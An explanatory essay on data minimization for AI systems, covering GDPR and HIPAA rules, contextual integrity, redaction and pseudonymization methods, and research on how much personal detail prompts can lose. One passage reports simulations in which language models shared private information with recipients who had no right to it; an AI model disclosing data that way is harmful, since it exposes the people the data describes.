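# Data minimization and the context that AI models and human overseers need

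## What data minimization requires and how it removes context

Data minimization means using no more personal data than a stated purpose requires. Many privacy laws require it. In AI systems, engineers carry it out by deleting details from text, passing on summaries instead of full records, sending sensitive requests to a restricted model, and collecting or keeping fewer records. These measures protect people, but they can also remove facts that a model, or the person checking it, needs.

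In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI model to sort referral letters by urgency, and a privacy filter deletes names, places, dates and occupations from each letter before the model receives it. One letter describes a mining engineer with a fever and a headache who flew home from northern Mozambique nine days earlier. The filtered copy describes only a man with a fever and a headache. The model classifies it as probable influenza, not urgent, and gives sensible reasons. A nurse checks every classification against the letter, but she sees the same filtered copy, which supports the model's reasons, so neither she nor the model considers malaria.

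The model in this story is the reasoner, meaning the model or person who must reach an answer from the data supplied. The nurse is the overseer, a term that also covers auditors and automated monitors that check a reasoner's work. She could have caught a misreading of the letter, but not an error that the filter had already introduced into it.

The details the filter removed were all personal data. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines personal data broadly, as any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A direct identifier, such as a name or a passport number, identifies one person by itself. Quasi-identifiers are details that identify someone in combination. For example, many people have a fever and many work in mining, but probably only one mining engineer in a given town came back from Mozambique on a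 given day. Quasi-identifiers cause most of the difficulty because the task so often depends on them. Age, place, date and occupation often change a diagnosis, while a patient's name rarely does.

The broad definition looks likely to last. On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed on a negotiating position for simplifying the bloc's data rules (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymization, which replaces identifiers with consistent stand-ins, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations on the final text were still to come.

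### The European and American rules

Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Neighbouring clauses require an organization to use data only in ways compatible with the purposes for which it collected the data, and limit how long it may keep the data in identifiable form. Article 5(2) requires the organization to demonstrate that it complies.

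The text lists "adequate" before "limited", and adequacy can require keeping more data. People who build privacy filters tend to work from "limited". Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (Information Commissioner's Office), applies a British version with the same wording and explains "adequate" as sufficient to properly fulfil the stated purpose. Its guidance says data may be inadequate when someone makes decisions about a person from "an incomplete understanding of the facts". The filtered referral letter comes close to that description. The hospital limited the data but left it inadequate, so on the ICO's reading it failed the same clause that the filter was meant to satisfy.

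The ICO also tells organizations not to collect data on the off-chance that it will be useful. Its example is an employer that records blood groups in case of accidents. The employer can justify this for staff who do hazardous work, even if no accident ever happens, but probably not for other staff. The right amount of data can therefore differ between people in the same organization. British law sets no threshold, because it doesn't define "adequate", "relevant" or "limited".

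The main American counterpart covers only health care. Regulations under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) bind hospitals, insurers and similar organizations, and the contractors who handle their records. Under section 164.502(b) of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), these organizations and contractors must make "reasonable efforts to limit protected health information to the minimum necessary" for the intended purpose. The requirement does not apply to records that meet HIPAA's separate de-identification standard.

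The same section lists exceptions to the minimum-necessary rule, starting with disclosures to, or requests by, a health care provider for treatment. A specialist who asks another hospital for a patient's file in order to treat them can therefore receive all of it. For use inside a hospital, by contrast, *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, describes policies that sort staff by role and state which kinds of information each role needs. Such a policy may give the doctors and nurses treating a patient access to the entire record, as long as it says so explicitly and gives a justification. The department's advisory committee on health data reviewed the standard and recommended leaving the treatment exception unchanged (NCVHS, 2016).

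The GDPR and HIPAA guard against too little data in different ways. The GDPR has a general requirement that data be adequate, which applies in every case but is vague. HIPAA's minimum-necessary standard has no such requirement, but it is suspended when health care providers receive data for treatment, where a missing fact is most likely to hurt someone. The rule requires contractors ("business associates") to keep to the minimum, and a company that runs an AI model for a hospital looks more like a contractor than a clinician. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that the exception covers data it gives to the model, even for treatment.

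### Why minimize at all

The simplest argument for data minimization is that nobody can steal a record that no longer exists, and that every extra copy of a record is another place to steal it from. This argument is also the hardest to answer, because it applies even to organizations with good intentions.

The second worry is secondary use, where data that people gave for one purpose is used for another. Purpose limitation is supposed to prevent this, but Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* that companies tend to define their purposes so broadly, for example as "improving services", that almost any data counts as necessary. They also describe how tracking pixels and similar code from the web now send chatbot users' prompts, the generated titles of their conversations and links to those conversations to outside firms that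 make their money from advertising.

Several harmless facts can also add up to a sensitive one that the person never disclosed, and an AI system with a long memory has many facts to combine. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), a paper on such memory, argues that an assessment of privacy harm must cover both the collection of data and whatever someone later infers from the data or carries into another setting. An organization that holds less data has less to combine, so it can prevent inferences without having to foresee each one.

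In *Data Minimization is Imperative for the Age of AI Agents*, Frischmann and Schneier (2026) apply these points to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user without supervision, such as finding and booking a flight. Agents persist over time, so they see data from many parts of a person's life. They hand tasks to other agents and tools across organizational and national borders, and they can use what they know about people to manipulate them. Frischmann and Schneier want a legal default under which companies collect and use only the data strictly necessary for a task that the user has specified and authorized, with exceptions only for demonstrably informed consent. They don't expect the market to produce this default. They note that law firms, hospitals and banks already negotiate such limits with their suppliers, while consumers are told to hand over everything.

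They also argue that requiring users to authorize each task explicitly limits what an agent does as well as what it knows, because the agent has less room to go looking for things to do. The travel example in Kochar and colleagues shows why some limit is needed. A user asks one agent to book a trip. That agent delegates to a travel agent, which calls a booking system and a hotel's agent. The user's name and dates reach all three, although the user knows only about the first agent.

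The diagnosis seems right, and experiments suggest that minimizing data often does little harm to a model's answers. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) reports a search for the least personal data that a prompt could contain while the answer stayed good enough. The strongest models needed very little, but smaller models tolerated far less removal. The weak point is the phrase "strictly necessary", which presupposes that somebody can say in advance what data a task needs. Kochar and colleagues, whose paper Frischmann co-wrote, list this as an unsolved problem when users state tasks in ordinary language. Frischmann and Schneier don't address what happens when that judgment is wrong and the agent gets too little data.

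### Contextual integrity

Minimization limits the amount of data. Under another approach, contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether a particular flow of information suits its setting. Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, developed this approach in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where older theories had trouble finding a violation because the surveillance reveals nothing secret.

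Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the terms on which the information passes (such as in confidence or under legal compulsion). Privacy is preserved when the flow fits the legitimate norms of its context, and changing any one parameter can violate those norms. For example, a camera in a public square records what any passer-by sees, but the people being recorded can't see the person behind the camera as they could a passer-by. The terms on which the information passes have therefore changed, even though the information is the same.

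In the referral case, the patient tells a family doctor where he has been, and the doctor tells the hospital. This follows medical norms, but passing the same information to his employer or an advertiser would violate the norms under which he spoke. Nissenbaum states explicitly that her theory does not equate privacy with minimization or presume in favour of stopping information. On this view, giving the travel history to the triage model can be fully compatible with the patient's privacy, provided that the model's operator keeps it confidential and does nothing else with it. The supposed trade-off between privacy and a correct diagnosis mostly disappears, and the main concern becomes the conditions under which the information is shared.

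It is less clear that AI systems can keep to such conditions. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) describes simulated conversations in which one language model held private information and another sought it. The holders shared the information with rightful recipients when it was needed, but also with recipients who had no right to it. Although these were simulations, the results count in favour of removing data before it reaches a model, because a model cannot disclose a fact it never received.

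Researchers also disagree about whether contextual integrity suits AI agents. *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*, a Google Research blog post by two researchers, uses the theory as the inspiration for a research programme on agents that respect the norms of each setting. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports a more sceptical position, that the theory must be abandoned because agents work in many contexts at once and some of those contexts have no settled norms yet. The objection is weaker for an established setting like a hospital, where people have long known who may see a patient's history.

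### Four operations that remove context

Redaction deletes a piece of text or replaces it with a blank or a label such as [NAME]. Milder methods include abstraction, which replaces "New York" with "a US city", and pseudonyms, which give each person a consistent stand-in so that a reader can still tell when two sentences concern the same patient. A label shows where text is missing, but the filter in the referral case left no marks, which is one reason why neither the model nor the nurse asked about the missing text. Over-redaction removes text that identified no one and that the task may have needed.

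Summarization replaces a record with a shorter account of it. Whoever writes the summary, person or model, decides what matters before knowing every question a later reader will have. The ICO discusses an older example of this problem, in which a family doctor's file may hold only a consultant's letter while the hospital's file holds the details. The ICO says the letter should then contain enough information to trace the hospital's record.

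Routing sends a request to a particular model or computing environment based on how sensitive its contents are. This may leave the text intact but still remove context, because a restricted model may have no access to the patient's earlier files or to a search tool. The restricted model may also be worse at reasoning.

After redaction, someone usually still has the full letter and can check it if a doubt arises, but there is no original to check if the data was deleted or never collected. If the hospital never recorded the travel history, or erased it after a month, an investigator who later asks why the patient was sent home can't consult that history. Some laws require organizations to keep certain records for this reason.

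### The data processing inequality

A result from information theory states exactly what redaction and summarization can cost. Let X be the full letter, Y the right answer (malaria or something else), and Z the version that remains after processing. Suppose that the filter works from the letter alone, with no other source of information about the patient. Then

I(X; Y) ≥ I(Z; Y)

where I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. This is the data processing inequality. No transformation of X, however clever, can add information about Y. The best it can do is lose none, and the two sides are equal when Z retains everything in X that bears on the answer. Deleting the patient's name comes very close to equality. Deleting Mozambique does not.

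The inequality also applies to the model's classification and written reasons, because both derive from Z. A nurse who has only the filtered letter and the model's output therefore has no more information about this patient's illness than Z contained. Calling the patient would add information from outside the chain, which a second reviewer with the same papers could not do.

More data does not always give better answers. The data processing inequality concerns the information that is present, which a reasoner may use badly. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) study a simple task, sorting noisy measurements into two classes. A classifier that knows the true probabilities never does better on processed data than on the original, but one that has to learn from a finite number of examples can. When both classes have the same number of examples,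 there is always some processing that lowers the learned classifier's (approximate) error rate.

Reducing the number of measurements can greatly lower a classifier's error. Suppose a classifier learns from ten examples per class, with 1,000 measurements per example, and the classes are far enough apart that the ideal classifier errs 2.3% of the time. Turgeman and Tirer's formula predicts an error rate of about 30% for the learned classifier on the raw data and about 10% after a suitable reduction to 100 measurements. With so few examples, the classifier fits noise as if it were signal, and the reduction removes most of the noise.

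Something similar can happen when a model or a person reads a file. Irrelevant pages distract, and a name that suggests a patient's ethnicity may bias a judgement it has no bearing on. Deleting such details protects the patient and may improve the answer. But the reduction in Turgeman and Tirer's proof fully preserves the component of the data that separates the two classes and discards only variation within them. A privacy filter instead removes what could identify someone, and whether that is noise or the one fact that pointed to malaria depends on the task.

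## Working out what the task needs

A detail matters to a task if knowing it would change what someone decides. Decision theory measures this by the value of information, which is the average loss from deciding without the detail minus the average loss from deciding with it. A designer can estimate this before removing anything if someone can state the decision, the risks and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

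### What one detail is worth

Suppose a clinic must decide which patients to test for a disease. Half of its patients are old and have a 30% risk of the disease, and half are young and have a 1% risk. A missed case is a loss of 9 units, and a needless test is a loss of 1. For a patient whose risk is p, the average loss is 9p without the test and 1 − p with it, so testing is better when the risk is above 10%.

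| | Old patient | Young patient | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age known | test, 0.70 | no test, 0.09 | 0.395 |
| Age removed | test, 0.70 | test, 0.99 | 0.845 |

Without ages, every patient appears to have the average risk of 15.5%, so the clinic tests everyone. Knowing ages would reduce the average loss per patient from 0.845 to 0.395, a difference of 0.45. The extra loss without ages falls entirely on young patients, who get tests they don't need. If the loss from a missed case were 5 units instead of 9, testing would be worthwhile only above a risk of about 17%. A clinic that couldn't see ages would then test nobody, and old patients with the disease would go undiagnosed.

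A detail can be informative and still have no value for a decision. If young patients had a 12% risk, the clinic would test everyone whether or not it knew their ages. Age would still help predict who is ill, so deleting it would lose some of the mutual information that the data processing inequality describes, but no decision would change. The clinic also never needs a date of birth, because "old" or "young" is enough to get the full 0.45.

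This value has to be weighed against the privacy cost of showing the detail. *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services* (2014) defines the cost of revealing a set of attributes as the sum of how easily the set identifies the person and how sensitive each attribute feels. Sensitivity can be added up attribute by attribute, but identifiability has to be measured for the whole set, because quasi-identifiers single people out in combination.

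The value of a detail also depends on what else is in the record. If a reader knows from a letter that the patient is retired, the patient's age is nearly redundant. A trip to Mozambique suggests malaria far more strongly if it was nine days ago than if it was nine years ago. Scoring details one at a time can therefore overstate or understate their value. The hardest part is probably weighing a loss of privacy against needless tests, because there is no agreed way to compare them.

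### A search for the least revealing prompt

A designer can avoid pricing privacy by fixing how good the answer must be and then removing as much as that allows. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, by Jijie Zhou, Niloofar Mireshghallah and Tianshi Li, does this for messages to language models. A message x contains some number of sensitive spans, which are short stretches of text such as a name, a date or an illness. The aim is to choose an action for each span so as to

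maximize Priv(τ(x; a)) subject to Util(R(F(τ(x; a)))) ≥ γ

Here a is the list of chosen actions, τ(x; a) is the message after applying them, and Priv measures how private that message is. F is the model that answers, and R replaces any stand-ins in the answer with the original details. Util scores the result, and γ is the lowest acceptable score. The available actions, from least to most protective, are to retain a span, abstract it or redact it.

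Because quality must meet a minimum, no gain in privacy can make up for an answer that falls below it. This is fairly close to the GDPR's wording, with "adequate" as the minimum and "limited" as the privacy to maximize. If the clinic required an average cost of at most 0.40, its filter would have to keep age, however much patients disliked sharing it.

Zhou and colleagues look for the best list of actions with a procedure they call freeze-then-search. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, first marks the sensitive spans, groups different names for the same thing (such as "New York City" and "NYC") and writes a broader description of each. A program then takes these steps:

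1. It redacts one span, leaves all the others in place and tests the model's answer. It does the same with the span abstracted. If both versions fail, it freezes the span, which then stays in every later version. It repeats this for each span.
2. It builds the most private version still allowed, redacting every unfrozen span, or abstracting it if redaction failed in step 1.
3. It tests the answer to this version. If the answer passes, the search ends.
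4. If the answer fails, the program creates several new versions, each of which loosens one span by one step (from redacted to abstracted, or from abstracted to retained), and adds them to a queue.
5. It takes the most private version from the queue and returns to step 3. If nothing ever passes, it returns the original message.

The order matters because each unfrozen span triples the number of versions. Nine unfrozen spans, about the average number marked in the medical questions, allow 3⁹ = 19,683 versions.

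To pass on a multiple-choice question, the model must pick the right option in all five runs. For an open-ended request, GPT-4o judges whether the answer covers the key points the user raised, using the model's answer to the full message as the reference.

A smaller model decides which of two versions is more private. Zhou and colleagues trained it on 4,840 pairs labelled by a stronger model and compared its choices with those of human raters on 150 other pairs. It agreed with the raters on 71% of the 150 pairs, and on 89% of those where at least four-fifths of the raters agreed with each other. The raters agreed less than that on more than half of the pairs, so which version is most private depends partly on who is judging.

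### What the search could remove

The experiments used 533 prompts from four datasets. ShareGPT (176 prompts) and WildChat (139) contain real conversations with chatbots, while MedQA (108) and CaseHOLD (110) contain multiple-choice questions in medicine and law. Nine models answered the prompts, ranging from GPT-5 to Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters and is small enough to run on a user's own device. All nine date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models have since appeared. For five of the models, the table gives the percentages of sensitive spans that the search redacted and retained. The search abstracted the remaining spans.

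| Model | Conversations, redacted | Conversations, retained | Exam questions, redacted | Exam questions, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 5.7 | 97.1 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8 | 14.0 | 97.2 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9 | 18.1 | 91.7 | 3.7 |
| Exaone Deep 32B | 60.4 | 22.2 | 75.0 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3 | 69.7 | 32.1 | 56.2 |

GPT-5 tolerated the removal of more than four times as many details as the smallest model did, which matters for any system that sends sensitive requests to a small local model. Tolerance was only loosely related to model size, though. Exaone Deep, with 32 billion parameters, tolerated less removal than a Qwen model with 7 billion.

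In the ShareGPT conversations, the search kept 85 of 1,190 spans for GPT-5, and 74 of those were places or times. It almost always removed the names of people and organizations. The filter in the referral case treated all of these details alike, even though the diagnosis required the place and the date.

### Models misjudge what they need

A working filter has to predict these results, since it must act before the answering model sees the prompt. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave the models each message with its marked spans and the possible replacements, and asked them to hide as much as they could without harming the answer. The models did this badly, mostly by oversharing. On ShareGPT, GPT-5 redacted 13.8% of spans, while the search had redacted 82.9%. GPT-4.1 redacted 3 spans out of 1,190 and abstracted nearly all the rest. Qwen2.5-0.5B could not produce a usable list of choices.

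The main comparison scores every model's predictions against the search results for GPT-5, which puts models that need more context at a disadvantage. But the detailed tables show a similar gap when each model's predictions are compared with its own search results. For Claude Sonnet 4, the search redacted 70.3% of the ShareGPT spans, while the model's predictions redacted 1.2%.

Some predictions hid too much and spoiled the answer. Others hid more than the search had, and the answer still passed, especially on the open-ended prompts. So the search does not always find the true minimum, which means the models' oversharing may be somewhat worse than the figures suggest.

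Zhou and colleagues suggest that models may lack awareness of what information they need. Caution could be part of the explanation, because a model that abstracts a detail instead of redacting it gives up a little privacy but is less likely to lose the answer. That policy would be right for a clinic where a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless test. But caution doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 abstracted all four email addresses in the ShareGPT prompts, since the search had shown that it needed none of them.

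### How far the results carry

The exam results come from very easy questions. Zhou and colleagues kept a question only if all nine models, including the smallest, answered the full version correctly five times out of five. This filter makes sense because any later failure must then come from the removal. But a question that a half-billion-parameter model always gets right probably contains more clues than it needs, or is familiar from training. The results are therefore weak evidence about hard cases, where one odd detail may decide the answer.

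The legal and medical questions also differ in the kind of information marked for removal. In CaseHOLD, 392 of the 402 marked spans were names, organizations, places or times. Most of these seem to have no bearing on the point of law, so a filter can delete them safely. In MedQA, 743 of the 976 spans were health details, and GPT-5 still answered correctly with 95% of those redacted. Diagnosis normally depends on such details, so the model must have relied on the answer options, on text the detector left unmarked, or on memory of the question.

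The answer options alone can give a model a lot of information about a multiple-choice question. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports a test of fourteen current models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks, including MedQA. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the models had to answer without the options. The strongest models could also reconstruct one in four hidden questions from the options. Accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, so memorization alone does not explain the high scores, but it could still help a model fill in redacted symptoms. Neither options nor memorized benchmark questions would be available for a referral letter, which has no options and has never appeared in a benchmark.

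Heavy masking of medical questions without this preselection has produced less encouraging results, though they are hard to interpret. Gu, Wan and colleagues (2026, *PromptGraph*) tested an on-device filter that hid almost 90% of the sensitive content in MedQA questions. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters then answered only 25% to 34% of the questions correctly. Gu and colleagues report no score for the unmasked questions, and a method that hid only about a fifth of the content scored slightly lower with all three models, so masking may not be the main cause.

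Their other comparison is more useful. The filter estimates which spans depend on each other by checking how much harder one is to predict when the other is missing, and it applies a penalty for each broken link. Without that penalty, the share hidden from one of the models rose from 88% to 94% and its accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. Links between details seem to matter, as they do for the trip and its date. Still, predictability is a rough guide to relevance, because medical knowledge, not the wording of the letter, connects Mozambique to a fever.

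The search also defines "need" too narrowly, because it treats a detail as unnecessary if the model gets the right answer without it. For MedQA, this classifies nearly all of the evidence as unnecessary, because the model can reach the answer some other way. A nurse who has to check the answer can't follow that route and may need details that the model can do without, but the formula has no term for the overseer's needs.

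Even where its results hold, the search cannot serve as a privacy filter. Step 1 sends the answering model a series of nearly complete copies of the original message, each missing one detail, so the model's operator has seen everything by the time the search finds the least revealing version. For exam questions, the search also needs the right answer in advance. The results are best read as an estimate of how much detail can be removed. That estimate is probably too high, because the search stops at the first version that passes, even if it passed by luck.

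### Predicting need on the device

Some personal information can be removed without affecting the task. In an audit described in *ToolMinimize* (2026), AI agents' calls to outside tools contained nearly six personal details each, about 3.7 of them unnecessary. Even travel and financial queries included health information. Rewriting the calls cut the exposure score from about 14 to 0.59, and the agents still completed every task. A stricter checker reduced the score to 0.47, but only 3% of tasks succeeded.

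*SPILLage* (2026) reports that deleting irrelevant personal information beforehand raised agents' success in shopping tasks on live websites by up to 17.9%.

Details are harder to filter when one task needs them and another doesn't. Huang, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Need to Know*, give the example of a peanut allergy, which matters when a user asks for hiking snacks but not when they ask for a script that renames files. A filter that works by type of information has to treat the allergy the same way in both requests. The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters to rewrite requests on the user's device, and built a benchmark of 3,167 requests labeled to show which details are essential. The rewriter's average usefulness score was up to 10.1 points higher than those of other on-device methods.

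The labels for essential details call for some caution. For the everyday requests that Huang and colleagues generated, the procedure set which details were essential before a model wrote the text. For the 950 medical questions, GPT-4o picked out the decisive findings using the worked solution. That should be easier than predicting what is needed without seeing the solution, a task models did very badly on, but these labels are still a model's opinion and not a test of whether the answer changes when a detail is removed. The medical labels do count symptoms as essential, which seems a better standard for medicine than whether a model can guess the answer without them.

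*Minim* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that operate a screen. A local model scores each element on the screen separately for how sensitive it is and how necessary it is to the current task. A login code, for example, is necessary for signing in but not for summarizing an email. The system removes unnecessary elements, replaces the contents of necessary but sensitive ones with placeholders, and keeps the rest.

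Seeam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PrivScope*, work out in advance how much detail a task needs. Testing whether a version of a request is good enough requires a call to the cloud model, so searching on every request would disclose more information than it protected. On representative tasks, they try each type of detail from coarse to fine (region, city, neighbourhood, exact address) and record the coarsest level that works. In use, a small model on the device selects the details the cloud model needs, and the system sends them at the recorded level.

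They tested this on 100 requests to find a medical provider. With GPT-4o-mini as the cloud model, 82% of requests succeeded, compared with 87% with no protection and 73% with Presidio, a standard redaction tool. An attacking model recovered 23% of the private values, down from 64%. The filter took about three seconds per request, while Presidio took a small fraction of a second. With the filter, 88% of requests still revealed at least one sensitive fact, compared with 96% without protection, so it mainly reduced how much each request revealed, rather than how many requests revealed anything.

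All three systems are designed to withhold details in doubtful cases. In the training scheme of Huang and colleagues, a rewrite that leaks one irrelevant detail scores worse than one that loses every essential detail. Yu and colleagues give the heaviest penalty for judging a sensitive, unneeded element to be necessary. Seeam and colleagues' system keeps a detail on the device whenever the local model is uncertain. Withholding works well in a search for a dentist, because the device still holds the exact address and can use it to rank the results, but it works badly in triage, where the cloud model needs the detail to make its judgement. A hospital would want to base these penalties on the harm each kind of error does in its own setting, as in the clinic example, and might well reverse them.

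Calibrating in advance can also miss rare cases. Suppose one referral letter in 500 mentions a trip that should change its urgency. A calibration set of 100 letters then has about an 82% chance of containing none, in which case the procedure would record travel history as unnecessary. The designer has to add such cases deliberately, and only someone with the relevant medical knowledge can identify them. The resulting rule could be conditional, such as keeping travel history whenever the letter mentions a fever.

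A system can also send little at first and let the model ask for more. Seeam and colleagues point out that naming a city and later the neighbourhood reveals hardly more than naming the neighbourhood at once. *PrivMeSA* (2026) describes a medical system that learns when to consult remote specialist models, what to tell them and whether to answer their follow-up questions. Its training rewards correct diagnoses and also counts how many people would match all the information disclosed so far to all the specialists combined. With the referral letter, such a system could hold back the travel history until a specialist model asked about it, but the malaria would go unnoticed if no model asked.

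## Choosing how to hide identifiers in text

Once a designer knows which details a task doesn't need, they must choose whether the filter replaces or deletes them. This choice also affects the details that remain, because names, dates and numbers connect the sentences of a text.

### One complaint, five ways

Suppose a bank uses a model to assess this complaint:

> On 3 March Maria Lopez opened account 40718822 at the Leeds branch. On 10 March her brother Daniel withdrew £4,800 from account 40718822. Maria reported it on 12 March. Daniel says she had agreed.

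The bank refunds unauthorized withdrawals that the customer reports within seven days. Maria reported this withdrawal after two days, so she should get her money back unless she had authorized it. The table shows what the model would receive from five filters that each hide names, dates, account numbers, places and amounts.

| Method | Complaint after filtering |
|---|---|
| Deletion | On opened account at the branch. On her brother withdrew from account. Reported it on. Says she had agreed. |
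| Typed labels | On [DATE] [NAME] opened account [NUMBER] at the [PLACE] branch. On [DATE] her brother [NAME] withdrew [AMOUNT] from account [NUMBER]. [NAME] reported it on [DATE]. [NAME] says she had agreed. |
| Consistent pseudonyms | On Date A Person A opened Account A at the Place A branch. On Date B her brother Person B withdrew Amount A from Account A. Person A reported it on Date C. Person B says she had agreed. |
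| Abstraction | In March a customer opened a bank account at a branch in northern England. In March her brother withdrew several thousand pounds from a bank account. Someone reported it in March. Someone says she had agreed. |
| Surrogates | On 5 June Helen Price opened account 59320146 at the Bristol branch. On 9 June her brother Mark withdrew £1,250 from account 59320146. Helen reported it on 28 June. Mark says she had agreed. |

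After deletion, the complaint still mentions a brother, a withdrawal and a dispute. The family relationship remains because "her brother" is not an identifier, but a reader can't tell who reported the withdrawal or whether the money came from the account in the first sentence. Deletion also removes the place and amount. The order of events is clear only because the complaint happens to describe them in order.

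Typed labels make the text readable again and show what kind of detail is missing. But if Maria and Daniel both become [NAME], a reader can't tell them apart.

Consistent pseudonyms solve that problem by showing whether two mentions refer to the same thing. The model can tell that Person A opened Account A and reported the withdrawal from it. But it can't tell whether Date C falls within seven days of Date B, or whether Amount A is £4.80 or £4,800. More informative pseudonyms could help. For example, "Day 1", "Day 8" and "Day 10" would hide the calendar dates but still show whether the deadline was met.

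Abstraction still shows roughly how large the withdrawal was and where the branch is, but it hides which account was involved and who complained. It also reduces the date to "March", which is too vague to check against a seven-day limit.

With surrogates, the text looks complete. The people, the account and the family relationship stay distinct, but the dates, place and amount are false. In this version, Helen reported the withdrawal after 19 days, so a model would correctly apply the bank's rule and refuse Maria's refund. Nothing in the text suggests an error. Moving every date by the same number of days, a common method for medical records, would have prevented this error.

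### When one person becomes several

A bank's file would normally contain several messages about the complaint. Suppose the filter restarts its lettering in each one. Maria is Person A in her complaint. Daniel mentions himself first in his reply, so there he is Person A and she is Person B. A call log names two members of staff before Maria, which makes her Person C. The model now has three labels for one customer, and two of them also belong to her brother. Random codes would avoid the mix-up with Daniel, but Maria would still look like three unrelated people.

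tianpan.co's *The Redaction Layer Your Agent Cannot Reason Through*, a blog post, gives a similar example and explains why companies miss the problem. A privacy review checks whether a name leaves the company's systems. It doesn't usually check whether two mentions of the same person still match.

*The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with surrogates. The system it tested derived each surrogate from the original name with a secret key, so the same spelling always produced the same surrogate. In emails from the energy company Enron, a person's surrogate still changed between messages at a rate of 37.7%, and an organization's at 48.6%. The system treated "Dr. Weber" and "weber" as the same name, but not "Weber" and "Kay Weber". Different organizations also shared a surrogate at a rate of 17.3%. Looser matching would presumably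 link more of one person's names, but it would also give more relatives, such as Maria and Daniel Lopez, the same surrogate.

At a minimum, a filter needs a single mapping from real values to substitutes for the whole case. *CAMP* (2026) describes a system that gives each real value the same substitute throughout a conversation. The system starts replacing values only when the combination of details becomes risky enough, and then rewrites the entire history. That keeps the history consistent, but the model's operator has already received the real values in the earlier messages.

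Using the same stand-in for a person throughout a set of texts carries a privacy risk, because an outsider can collect everything written about that person. The risk seems modest in the Enron emails. Maier and colleagues tested an attack that compares the words surrounding each name. It ranked the right person first for 72% of queries on the original emails, and for 0.9% after replacement. An attacker who could train on labelled examples reached 3.9%. The 0.9% and 3.9% rates are both well above chance, which was about 0.03%.

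### Tasks that depend on who is who

Replacing identifiers with typed labels lowers models' accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models* (Pal, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores before and after names, places, dates and similar details were replaced with labels such as NAME. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's leading model, judged whether film reviews were positive with 95.8% accuracy on the original text and 95.5% on the redacted text. On puzzles in which five people swap objects and the model must say who ends up with what, its accuracy fell from 100% to 8.8%.

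Pal and colleagues then redacted the puzzles again but left the names in, and accuracy recovered to 95%. On questions about dates, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 40.6% under full redaction, but only to 86.3% when just the names were hidden. The same filter can therefore have little effect on accuracy or sharply reduce it, depending on whether it hides the type of detail the question is about.

Replacing names with consistent pseudonyms can hide people's identities with little or no loss in a model's performance. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück et al., 2026) tested five replacement methods on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. One of the tests, MuSR, requires several steps of reasoning about long stories. A typical story mentions about nine different names and other identifying details a total of 67 times. The model scored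 0.70 with consistent pseudonyms, 0.58 with typed labels and 0.52 with blanks. Its score on the original stories was 0.70 in the main results and 0.73 in the comparison of methods, so pseudonyms lowered the score by at most 0.03.

Part of the gap between the methods may come from scoring. A program can turn "Person A" in an answer back into "Maria Lopez", but it can't restore the name behind [NAME], because that label could stand for any person in the text. Deußer and colleagues note that this probably lowered the scores for typed labels and blanks. A real user would face the same problem, so the lower scores partly reflect a real drawback of these methods.

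Consistent pseudonyms did much worse on RGB, a test in which the model answers questions from retrieved documents. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32, and the four other models' scores also fell sharply. Deußer and colleagues think that abstract labels disrupt combining information from several sources. One of their examples from another test shows a simpler limit, which is that numbered labels can show that two prices differ but not which is higher. The question described the euro's rise from $1.36 to $1.40 and asked what had happened to the currency. When labels replaced the two prices, the model concluded that the euro had fallen.

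### Questions across many records

Linking information across records is harder still. *CIPHER* (Roy Chowdhury, Roy Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 3,427 questions about Indian police reports, American consumers' complaints about financial companies, and hospital discharge notes. Answering each question requires both a structured field, such as the police station, and a fact stated only in the narrative, such as whether a person went missing. In the main test, a model receives about 40 records, including all the ones it needs.

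Even so, the median score across 135 combinations of model, method and type of record was only 26.5 out of 100, and no combination reached 50. Most errors came from choosing the wrong records or misreading the narratives, and few came from arithmetic. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 60 and 70 in a smaller trial, so the low scores are partly due to the models used in the main test.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compared redacted records with versions in which plausible details filled the gaps, using one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and seven ways of answering. With the gaps filled, the average score rose by 7.6 points on police reports and 3.7 points on hospital notes, but fell by 5.5 points on consumer complaints. Of the 21 combinations of record type and way of answering, 12 improved, eight got worse and one stayed the same.

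The police result is weaker evidence for surrogates than it looks. The original police reports were available, so the restored version could contain the real text instead of invented details. The gain also varied widely by prompting method. Scores rose by 23.2 points when the model was asked for a direct answer, but changed by less than two points with each of three other methods.

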